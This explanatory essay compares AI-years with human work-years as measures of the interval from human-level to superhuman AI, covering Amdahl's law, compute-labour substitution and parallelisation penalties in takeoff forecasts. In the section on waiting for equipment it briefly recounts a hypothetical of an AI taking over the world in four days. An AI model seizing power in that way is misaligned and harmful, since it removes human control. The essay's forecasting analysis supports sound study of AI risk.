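# Measuring the interval from human-level to superhuman AI in AI-years or in human work-years

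## What AI-years and human work-years count

Some forecasters expect AI systems to do most of the research that leads from human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. To estimate how long this would take, they divide the estimated amount of research by the rate at which the AI systems work. The amount of research can be measured in AI-years or human work-years. An AI-year is a year of thinking by one copy of an AI system. A human work-year is what one human researcher gets done in a year on the job.

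Suppose a laboratory runs a thousand copies of an AI researcher for one month, each thinking ten times as fast as a person. Each copy does ten months of thinking, so together they log 10,000 months, or about 833 AI-years. How many human work-years is that?

A machine that never stops runs for 8,760 hours a year, while a person who works forty hours a week for fifty weeks works 2,000. The laboratory's month of computing contains 7.3 million hours of thinking at human pace, which equals 833 AI-years or 3,650 human work-years. This 4.4-fold difference comes only from the number of hours counted in a year and doesn't reflect how good the copies' research is.

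The larger figure is not necessarily the better one. It counts a researcher's hours away from the desk as contributing nothing, though people do solve problems away from work and probably could not work well without sleep. It also depends on how the "ten times" was measured. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, describes an AI coder that works at 30 times human speed, meaning that its tasks take a thirtieth of the time, not necessarily that it writes or thinks 30 times as fast. If "time" there is calendar time, the 30 already includes nights and weekends, and multiplying by 4.4 counts them twice. A comparison of words written per hour would not include them.

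### Where the interval begins and ends

The idea that the interval might be short goes back to the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He didn't estimate how much design work each step would take, so his argument doesn't show how long the interval would be.

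Later writers argued about how long the interval would last. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asked how soon superintelligence would arrive once human-level AI existed. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

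The interval starts with human-level AI, which *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, whether it is one system or many working together. It ends with superhuman AI, or superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. "Much better" is vague, so Kokotajlo and Lifland try to make it more precise by requiring the AI to be roughly twice as far above the best professional as the best professional is above the median one.

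Takeoff is the passage from human-level to superhuman AI, and a fast takeoff lasts months or less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the speeds differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter guide for a reading group, his fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast by the first definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

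Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a framework that instead measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Its milestones require both a capable enough AI and enough computing power to run the copies that would replace every human doing those tasks, so they already include a quantity of labour. An estimate of the research needed to get from 20% to 100% covers a different interval from an estimate of the research between human-level AI and superintelligence, even if both are expressed in work-years.

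### The units and their other names

Calendar time is the time that passes outside the computer. AI-years measure time at each copy's own speed, so a copy running at ten times human speed accumulates ten AI-years per calendar year. Total AI-years equal the number of copies times their speed times the number of calendar years. A human work-year is a quantity of finished work. The conversion rate is the number of human work-years of research output that one AI-year produces. In the example, the answer 833 implies a conversion rate of 1, and the answer 3,650 implies a rate of 4.4.

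Even famous illustrations mix the two units. In a passage reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom imagined an emulation (a software copy) of a human brain that runs a million times faster than the original and finishes a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. In eight hours, such an emulation would do eight million hours of thinking. That is 913 years of uninterrupted thought, so a millennium is about right in AI-years, but it is 4,000 human work-years at 2,000 hours a year.

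These units go by several other names, which are used inconsistently. "Subjective years", which Kokotajlo and Lifland use for long projects by teams of AI agents, are AI-years from the AI's point of view. "Serial years" usually ignore the number of copies and measure the length of a single line of thought, which is speed times calendar time. In the thousand-copy laboratory, the month contains 833 AI-years but only ten serial months, the longest that any copy has thought about anything. "Person-years" is the most misleading term. It should mean human work-years, and often does, but some commenters on AI 2027 multiply copies by speed and call the product person-years, which assumes a conversion rate without stating it.

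Another unit, the human-only year, looks like a human work-year but is much larger, because it is a year of progress by a whole laboratory. Kokotajlo and Lifland use it to express how long the next advance would take if a fixed population of human researchers had to make it on a fixed supply of hardware, without help from the AI they had already built. Converting human-only years to human work-years requires the laboratory's headcount. If the laboratory employs 400 researchers, five human-only years contain 2,000 human work-years.

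### One multiplication, three assumptions

The step from AI labour to human labour usually takes the form of an identity:

human work-years = copies × speed × calendar years

The left-hand side of the formula is an amount of research done, and the right-hand side is total AI-years, an amount of thinking. For the two to be equal, a researcher who thinks ten times faster must finish ten times as much research, and a thousand copies must do a thousand times the work of one. Each copy must also be as good as a human researcher, because the formula has no term for quality, which is equivalent to setting quality to 1.

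In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson quoted an extreme example of this kind of multiplication in order to reject it. In the claim he quoted, a field that has had about a thousand average researchers at any one time gains a million emulated ones, each a hundred times as good as the average and running at a million times human speed. Research would then go a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

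The arithmetic is correct. Hanson's first objection was that an emulation running a million times as fast costs at least a million times as much, so cheap emulations at human speed do not imply cheap fast ones. This cost limits how many AI-years anyone can buy. Neither the objection nor the arithmetic establishes what an AI-year is worth.

Bostrom's book contains a distinction that lines up with the three assumptions. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the same reading group, summarises it:

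- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster at the things they can do.

The guide compares this to a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. These are three different improvements to a customer who wants one good cake by noon.

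The identity treats the number of copies and their speed as interchangeable. A thousand copies at ten times human speed and ten copies at a thousand times human speed both produce 10,000 AI-years in a calendar year. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates why the two may differ in practice with the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side would supply labour at the same rate but find it only a little sooner than one person would, unless they thought of a clever way to divide the search. The guide says that groups may have an advantage in their diversity of knowledge and approach, but adds that a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another.

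Quality is harder to measure than speed or the number of copies. According to the guide, it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a factor. The phrase "a hundred times as good", in the claim that Hanson quoted, puts a number on something that may have no scale. Good already saw that a machine could be ahead in speed without being ahead in quality. He gave the machine the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and man the advantage in imagination.

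### When each unit fits

Human work-years make sense if the remaining research is a roughly fixed amount of work, of a kind people have done before. Bostrom's model of takeoff allows for this. In the model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to that effort. If recalcitrance stays constant, a given gain in intelligence takes the same amount of effort, whoever supplies it. The natural way to estimate that amount is to look at how much human labour earlier advances took.

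A historical case from Hanson's side of the 2008 debate supports this picture. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, led a team that built computer tools in order to build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. According to Hanson, its tools still did not make it radically productive, even at improving its tools, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. His explanation was that most tools need a few key insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If AI research is like that, the interval consists of many jobs that resemble jobs already done, and somebody can at least try to add them up. One team's history is weak evidence, though, and Yudkowsky thought the case differed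 from AI in how quickly the output of the process becomes an input to it.

AI-years make more sense if AI does the work and no human team is a fair comparison. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, gives the example of chess and Go, where programs took only years to go from matching the best players to being so much stronger that human input no longer helped them. Perhaps no number of work-years would let a room of grandmasters match such a program's judgement of a position, in which case there is no rate for converting its work into human work-years. The same holds by definition for whatever a quality superintelligence can do that people cannot. AI-years can still be measured in these cases, because a laboratory can count its copies and hours of computing from its own records and only has to decide what it means by speed.

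AI-years measure the work put in, not the progress made. An AI-year late in the takeoff, when the copies are far more capable, will not produce the same progress as one at the start. Nobody has watched AI systems cross this interval, so no precedent supports an estimate that superintelligence is 10,000 AI-years away. A forecaster who uses human work-years can estimate the size of the interval from experience but has to guess the conversion rate. Using AI-years removes the need for a conversion rate, but the forecaster then has to guess the size of the interval.

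The guess matters because it fixes how many calendar months the forecast allows. Written out, with every quantity held constant along the way:

calendar years = human work-years needed ÷ (conversion rate × copies × speed)

For example, the thousand copies, running at ten times human speed, might do the work in an interval of 10,000 human work-years, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic.

| Conversion rate | Human work-years done per month | Calendar time for 10,000 human work-years |
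|---|---|---|
| 4.4 (every hour of the day counts, at full human quality) | 3,650 | under 3 months |
| 1 (an AI-year equals a human work-year) | 833 | 1 year |
| 0.1 (nine-tenths of the AI's thinking adds nothing) | 83 | 10 years |

The laboratory and its computers are the same in every row. A government that learned of the takeoff at its start would have less than three months to respond in the first row and a decade in the last. Adding copies would shorten all three times in proportion if the conversion rate stayed the same, but the rate may well fall as copies are added. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* said that the efficiency of intelligence does not scale linearly with resources.

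## Speed: whether a researcher who thinks fifty times faster does fifty years' work in a year

Suppose an AI researcher is exactly as good as a particular human researcher but thinks fifty times as fast. In a calendar year it completes fifty AI-years. If the job requires only thought, it also does the work the human would do in fifty years, so one AI-year equals one human work-year.

Speed looks like the safest of the three assumptions, because a single fast researcher has nobody to coordinate with and needs no ability that the human lacks. The assumption could still fail because other parts of research, such as running experiments and getting equipment, may go no faster than before.

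### Discoveries that have to come in order

The best case for counting speed in full comes from Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that what separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh is time, in the sense of events being able to happen one after another, which he called "serial causal depth". For example, nobody could invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and the inventors of the transistor needed somebody to have already discovered electricity and told them about it.

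Hiring more researchers does not give them more time to build one discovery on another. Intel, the chip maker, spent about 17% of its sales on research and development when Yudkowsky wrote, so doubling its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast would have been hard but possible. Intel did not do this. Yudkowsky inferred that it expected its largest gains from discoveries that build on the current ones, which a second team could not have started on yet. The inference is a little loose because, as Carl Shulman pointed out in commenting on a draft, Intel might also have been waiting to build on other people's discoveries.

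A faster thinker gets through a sequence of steps sooner, and brains are slow at sequences. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so whatever a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred steps in a row, even if billions of neurons work side by side. By Yudkowsky's estimate, a 2013 processor runs about 10^14 steps in a day. If people had talked without a break for the past 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks. A processor step accomplishes far less than a remark, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how fast an AI would think, but it suggests that hardware could support much longer chains of thought than a brain can manage in the same time.

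Yudkowsky also thought science has gained more from extra decades than from extra scientists, though he admitted he was judging most fields from a distance. If he was right, an AI-year gained by running faster is worth more than one gained by running another copy.

### Waiting for the equipment

One objection is that instruments don't speed up with the person using them. High-energy physicists, for example, have to wait for particle accelerators. Yudkowsky took this objection seriously, and thought that doubling every astronomer's thinking speed would only make them more frustrated about the limited telescope time. Pure mathematicians, by contrast, are limited by little except how quickly they have new ideas.

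He suggested checking whether a field's laboratories shut at night as a rough test of what limits its progress. If the equipment stands idle while the researchers sleep, the researchers are holding up the work more than the equipment is. Most laboratories do shut, whereas astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of apparatus time. The result for AI research is mixed, because the staff go home but the chips keep running.

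In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that takes over the world in four days, then complains that it had to wait twenty thousand subjective years for some custom-ordered proteins. He called this implausibly anthropomorphic, but it illustrates how AI-years can mislead. The wait counts as 20,000 AI-years, though a human waiting for the same delivery would have lost only four days. A forecaster who converted AI-years into human work-years one for one would credit the AI with 20,000 work-years of research that nobody did.

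One reply is that nobody has much reason to build faster instruments while human thinking is the limit, but once instruments become the limit, a sensible investor will put money into them. Yudkowsky accepted this, but noted that building new sensors and manipulators is slow compared with rewriting an algorithm. He expected a fast AI to spend some of its time waiting, though perhaps not very long as seen from outside. He also couldn't rule out that the first sufficiently advanced AI would already use a large share of the available computing power, and so be slow and hard to speed up. He doubted that faster hardware would be a key ongoing factor in an intelligence explosion, and expected more from better algorithms.

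In AI research, the equipment is mostly computers. Thinking faster doesn't shorten a six-week training run unless somebody finds a way to make the run smaller or spread it over more chips. Some hardware failures also need a person to repair them. As an example, one commenter on an essay about AI 2027 said that the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was meant to take a month or two but took over a year.

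### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this situation, known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the time a job takes becomes s times faster, and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Applied to the researcher who thinks fifty times faster, it gives the following.

| Share of the work that does not speed up | Years of work done in a calendar year | Conversion rate |
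|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 1 |
| 1% | 34 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 14 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.04 |

A researcher who used to spend one day in five waiting for results does less than five years' work in a year when thinking fifty times faster, because the results still take as long to arrive. Thinking even faster would barely help, since the waiting alone limits the gain to a factor of five.

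The same formula can be applied to the AI 2027 forecast. Its AI coder works at 30 times human speed and gives research a progress multiplier of 5, which means that AI software improves five times as fast as it would without AI help. For a 30-fold speed-up in coding to make research five times faster, coding must have taken up about 83% of research time. This share hardly depends on the coder's speed, since it would be 81% if coding became a hundred times faster and 80% if it became instantaneous. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not have to believe this exact figure, because an AI can also improve research by coding better or doing more of it. But a reader who thinks that coding is only half of the work should doubt that speed alone could give a multiplier of 5, because even instantaneous coding would then give only 2.

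The forecast's multipliers rise to 2,000 by the time of superintelligence. Work can speed up 2,000-fold only if at most 0.05% of it, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year, remains as slow as before.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman argued that AI research consists of many different activities, including collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and that some of them will be harder to automate than others. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already responded to this kind of objection. They argued that even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, progress can still more than double if the AI chooses much better experiments. Newman thought that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but that real research has too many activities for a gain in one to make up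 for delays in all the others.

He gave a numerical example in the comments. Suppose AI research has 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and hardly better at the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most a hundred times faster.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this can't happen at the later milestones because of how the forecast defines them. Its "superhuman AI researcher" can do the job of the best human researcher, only faster. If it is only as good as people at the ten stubborn activities but runs 30 times as fast, those activities also go 30 times faster, and the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. He asked Newman to consider pure mathematics, assuming for simplicity that it needs no computing. If a billion copies of each of the thousand best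 mathematicians ran at a thousand times human speed, he expected progress to be more than a thousand times faster, however many kinds of task mathematics contains. If AI research is different, the reason must be something other than the researchers' thinking, and he thought compute was the only serious candidate.

Newman largely accepted this. He wrote that his statements about Amdahl's law came mainly from misunderstanding the milestones, because he had taken "AI researcher" to cover a narrower set of skills. He still thought that AI would be incompetent at some activities for a while, and that many very fast agents that choose experiments badly might not be worth much. This is an objection to how soon the forecast has AI taking over the whole job, and it doesn't affect what speed is worth after that.

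Another commenter tried to apply the law in reverse, suggesting that human research may be slow because of one thing people happen to be bad at, and that an AI good at it would be far more than proportionally faster. Newman answered that no single activity holds up AI research to that extent, and nobody in the thread named one.

Greenblatt's reply seems right about automation, but it doesn't remove the slow share from the formula. After full automation, the slow share is the time experiments take to run, and the arithmetic is the same whether a person or a chip causes the delay. The share may be less fixed, though, because a laboratory with plenty of fast thinking can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and plan each one more carefully. How much the share shrinks depends on how far extra thinking can make up for limited computing power.

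### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, asked what would happen if researchers had much less time to think. They imagined three companies with the same total amount of computing, 10 million H100-years. An H100-year is one Nvidia H100 chip running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
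| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above the median | the usual mixture at a leading AI company | all world-class |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after automation, with 200,000 AI researchers that each work fifty times as fast as a person and so do fifty years of work in one calendar year. SlowCorp has undergone roughly the opposite change.

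They ask the reader to start with SlowCorp. It has as much computing available in a week as NormalCorp has in a year, but its few unexceptional staff have hardly any time to decide how to use it. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. Anyone who agrees that losing labour would be so damaging should, by symmetry, expect a similar gain from moving up to AutomatedCorp. This would make AutomatedCorp at least about ten times as productive as NormalCorp, and his best guess is around 20 times. By the same argument, a reader who thinks that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automation.

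A multiplier of 20 is large, but it implies a very low conversion rate. NormalCorp's staff do 4,000 human work-years in their year, so a company that gets twenty times as much done produces the equivalent of 80,000. To do so it uses 200,000 researchers for fifty years, or 10 million years of AI labour. Each of those years is worth 0.008 human work-years, which is about sixteen hours on the job. At a conversion rate of 1, AutomatedCorp would be 2,500 times as productive as NormalCorp. (The fifty already includes a factor of three for working around the clock.)

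Some of this loss comes from team size rather than speed, because AutomatedCorp also has fifty times the staff, and large teams lose some of their labour to duplication and coordination. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore treat the extra staff as only about a threefold increase in labour. Combined with the fifty-fold speed, this gives about 160 times as much effective labour for 20 times the progress. If progress rises as a constant power of labour, speed alone accounts for a factor of about 10, or less if the better staff also contributed to the progress. A researcher who thinks fifty times faster would then do at most about ten years' work in a year. This is only one interpretation of their guess, which rests entirely on intuition.

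Whether the guess is good depends on the symmetry, which Greenblatt gives several reasons to doubt. A week may be unfairly short, because people need some of it just to get started, so he suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks instead. He notes that fifty uninterrupted years might likewise be more productive than fifty separate years, though he expects the effect to be stronger for short periods. Staff quality also changes unevenly. SlowCorp loses its few best researchers, who may matter most, while AutomatedCorp gains many more people at a level NormalCorp already has.

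A more serious objection is that a company like NormalCorp already buys labour and computing in sensible proportions. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat with land and water. With a hundredth of the water, a farmer would harvest much less, but a hundred times as much would hardly help. If AI research is like this, SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp would do only slightly better.

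He answers that the proportions have never been stable. The computing that goes into AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and additional computing remained useful throughout. He also imagines aliens who think fifty times as slowly as people and whose best researchers match only our median ones. If they ran the same thought experiment on themselves and concluded that faster thinking would hardly help, they would be wrong, as the existing AI industry shows. Humans would need a special reason to think that the returns stop exactly at the human level.

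The aliens would probably do better than SlowCorp, though. SlowCorp does badly partly because it inherits methods from companies that have months to spare. Many large training runs take longer than a week, so it could not finish them. The aliens would have had their whole history to develop methods suited to slow thinkers with plenty of chips, such as automatic searches that need little supervision. If so, their step up to NormalCorp, which is the evidence for the human step up to AutomatedCorp, would be smaller by an unknown amount.

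### Whether thinking can replace computing

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It measures how easily one input takes the place of another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use about σ% more computing per researcher. The usual formula for a constant elasticity is

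research effort = [γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much computing counts. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so more thinking helps less and less, and research effort cannot rise above a ceiling however much labour there is. When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to compute^γ × labour^(1 − γ), which has no ceiling, though the gains from extra labour still shrink.

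Suppose labour and computing start with equal weight, and labour becomes fifty times as plentiful while the chips stay the same.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 50 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.7 | 3.4 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 4.9 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 7 times | none |
| 2.58 | 19 times | none |

The value 0.7 is an estimate for American manufacturing from Oberfield and Raval (2014). The research group Epoch AI used it in an argument about AI research, suggesting that the value there might be similar. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, discusses this argument and, with slightly different rounding, gives a ceiling of about 6. With that ceiling, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could not make AI software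 improve more than about six times as fast, so Greenblatt's 20 would be impossible. Forethought also cites economic estimates that would put the ceiling anywhere from 2 to 100.

It gives many reasons not to carry these estimates over to AI research. One that concerns speed directly is that economists estimate σ from changes in the number of workers per machine. No factory has had workers who think fifty times faster, so the estimates don't show what such workers would do. The data also usually cover only about a twofold range in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually find new methods that suit their new mix of inputs. That may take a factory years, but Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

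AI researchers can also learn a good deal from small models, whereas a manufacturer can't learn much by building a tiny washing machine. Forethought concludes that σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute probably wouldn't block a takeoff in its early stages, but it could well do so once AI software had become a few orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought calls these estimates very tentative, and much of its case rests on its judgement that the lower ceilings are implausible.

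Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI companies themselves. Their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. A larger shift towards computing as it became relatively cheaper implies a higher elasticity.

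This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes thinking and computing good substitutes. Then, instead of raw computing, they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest current models a company could afford. Chips had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so fast that the cost of each such experiment had risen faster than wages. With this measure the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at an elasticity of zero, extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

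So the same 27 observations support both the top row of the table and the bottom one. Which row to believe depends mostly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test, and clever planning can achieve a lot. The second model allows for such extrapolation, but in it the smallest useful experiment has to grow in proportion to the largest models.

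Forethought argues against the stricter view. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of near-full-size experiments anyone could run has fallen. Progress in algorithms did not slow. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, because then fewer experiments would have meant less progress. It is weaker evidence against 0.7, because companies were also hiring quickly, and the extra staff could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

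The data are only weak evidence either way. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing used for research, so they assumed it was one third of the computing used for training at every company and in every year. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu point out that the second could be badly wrong, because the assumption also holds the number of full-size experiments constant. Their headcounts include operations and product staff, and they had to piece together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

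They describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but one result matters more than that suggests. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the first model's estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. Because this is below 1, even the favourable model can imply a limit on what extra thinking achieves.

Later work has not settled the question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They prefer to ask how much more research gets done when AI becomes slightly more capable, which a laboratory might be able to measure without knowing the whole formula. By their rough calculation, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They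 estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. It has been rising, but they warn that it could fall again if experiments become the bottleneck.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), a formal model, explicitly leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing for experiments prevents a takeoff. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* includes computing, with an elasticity of 1 and a weight of about two thirds. With that weight, fifty times the labour would give 3.7 times the research effort, compared with 7 times in the table.

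Several of these writers propose running experiments instead of inferring the elasticity from old company accounts. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues would randomly vary both labour and computing between teams, but they note that this would be expensive. A laboratory could save money by using AI agents as the labour. It could save even more by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Using agents might also let the laboratory change how fast they run while keeping their number the same, which nobody can do with human staff.

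## Copies: whether many AI researchers add up to as many human ones

A laboratory that can't make its AI researcher think faster can still run more copies of it. Forecasts of a fast takeoff assume hundreds of thousands of copies, sometimes tens of millions. The formula that multiplies copies by speed treats each copy as one more researcher.

### How many copies a laboratory could run

Forecasters take the laboratory's computing power and divide it by what one copy needs to do a human's work. Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's takeoff framework, worked this out for GPT-4 in a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence:

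- Training GPT-4 took an estimated 3 × 10^25 operations. If the training lasted four months, OpenAI's chips were doing about 3 × 10^18 operations a second.
- A model of that size needs about 10^12 operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word.
- The same chips could therefore produce about 3 million tokens a second.
- At ten tokens a second per task, they could work on 300,000 tasks at once.

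The chips don't have enough memory to store the model 300,000 times, but one stored model can serve many tasks in parallel. So a "copy" in these forecasts is a separate stream of work.

The chips used to train a larger model can run more copies of it. Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and ten times as much training data. Training would then take a hundred times as much computing, but running the model would take only ten times as much, so the training chips could run ten times as many copies. Two generations after GPT-4, with a model Davidson called GPT-6 years before OpenAI used the name, this gives tens of millions of copies. If each copy were as good as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would grow from hundreds to tens of millions, or about 100,000-fold.

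To convert tasks into researchers, Davidson assumed that each token is as useful as a tenth of a second of a researcher's thought, so ten tokens a second equal one researcher. The computing figures provide no evidence for this. It restates the earlier assumption about quality, and it could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson and Daniel Eth, gives similar numbers: probably hundreds of thousands of copies for the frontier models of the time, and many millions within a few years. But Davidson and Eth also warn that the first AI able to automate AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. This is realistic, because reasoning models already do much better with more compute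 to think with.

Forethought expects this cost to fall soon afterwards, and estimates that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months. At that pace, a thousandfold improvement would take five years. The AI's own research would presumably shorten this, but a takeoff could still start with the labour of thousands of researchers and reach that of millions only later.

The division also assumes that all the chips run AI researchers and none run experiments. The AI 2027 forecast reserves some computing power for experiments and counts only the copies that run on the rest. This correction is small by comparison, since using half the chips for experiments only halves the number of copies.

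### Researchers multiplying 25-fold a year

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), focused more on how fast the number of copies grows. Running a model of a given ability has been getting about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing available for running models has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could support 25-fold yearly growth in the AI population. Once AI matches human researchers, this would be like the number of researchers growing 25-fold a year instead of the actual 4% or 5%. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, so they said that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than people's.

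A critic who works in cognitive science thought the comparison unfair because it credits AI with better hardware and software but counts only the number of human researchers, who also get more computing and better tools every year. This is a fair objection to the figure of 500, but even if better tools made each person 10% more productive every year, AI labour would still be growing about 170 times faster than human labour.

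The critic's doubts about extrapolation seem more important. The trends depend on one another, because investors would probably spend less on chips if progress in algorithms slowed. Many technologies also improve quickly at first and then much more slowly, as genome sequencing did. Growth of 25-fold a year for ten years would multiply the workforce by 95 trillion. One defender of the argument published that figure, then explained that it was only meant to illustrate exponential growth.

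Even if the trend continues, it measures only the number of copies. A workforce that grows 25-fold does less than 25 times as much research if its members interfere with each other's work.

### People and months

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and wrote about it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Software managers at the time measured jobs in man-months, as if twelve people could do in one month what one person does in twelve. Brooks argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a job without talking to each other, as in picking cotton. His counterexample is pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it.

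Most software lies in between. Some steps have to wait for others, and programmers whose parts must fit together have to keep each other informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950.

New staff also take up the time of the people who train them. Suppose five programmers have a month of work left, and their manager hires five more. The newcomers spend their first month learning the project, and teaching them takes half of the veterans' time. At the end of the month half the work remains, and all ten need another week to finish it, so the hiring has delayed the project by a week. If four months of work had been left, the same hiring would have saved more than a month.

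Economists summarise losses of this kind with an exponent, λ (lambda):

research output = (number of researchers)^λ

Doing twice as much research takes twice as many researchers if the exponent λ is 1, and four times as many if it is 0.5. The shortfall is called the parallelisation penalty, or the "stepping on toes" effect, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's discoveries. The exponent became standard in growth economics after Charles Jones used it in a 1995 model, and takeoff models also use it.

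### What lambda might be

λ is hard to estimate from history. Suppose a field's staff grows tenfold over forty years while its rate of progress stays the same. The extra researchers may have mostly repeated each other's work, which would mean a low λ. Or the remaining problems may have become ten times as hard, so that all the extra researchers were needed, in which case λ could be 1. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to enlarge a field suddenly, before its problems changed, and compare it with a similar field that stayed small.

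Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty when he looked at science as a whole. In his view the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although there were vastly more scientists in the later period. He considered several explanations:

- Problems may be getting harder about as fast as fields add scientists.
- Science may consist mostly of discoveries that build on one another, so that the extra people have little to do once the best ones are working on the most important problems.
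- Scientists may cling to old theories until they retire, as the physicist Max Planck complained, and adding more scientists doesn't make anyone retire sooner.
- An organisation may have room for only one to five "heroes" who are allowed to be important, which would explain why a ten-person start-up often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand.

AI researchers will run into the same limits as human ones if problems are getting harder or have to be solved in order, but they might not if the cause is stubbornness and status. Yudkowsky found these human failings the more plausible explanation, and concluded that a single AI spreading onto more hardware need not suffer from them. He offered no measurement that would favour one explanation over another.

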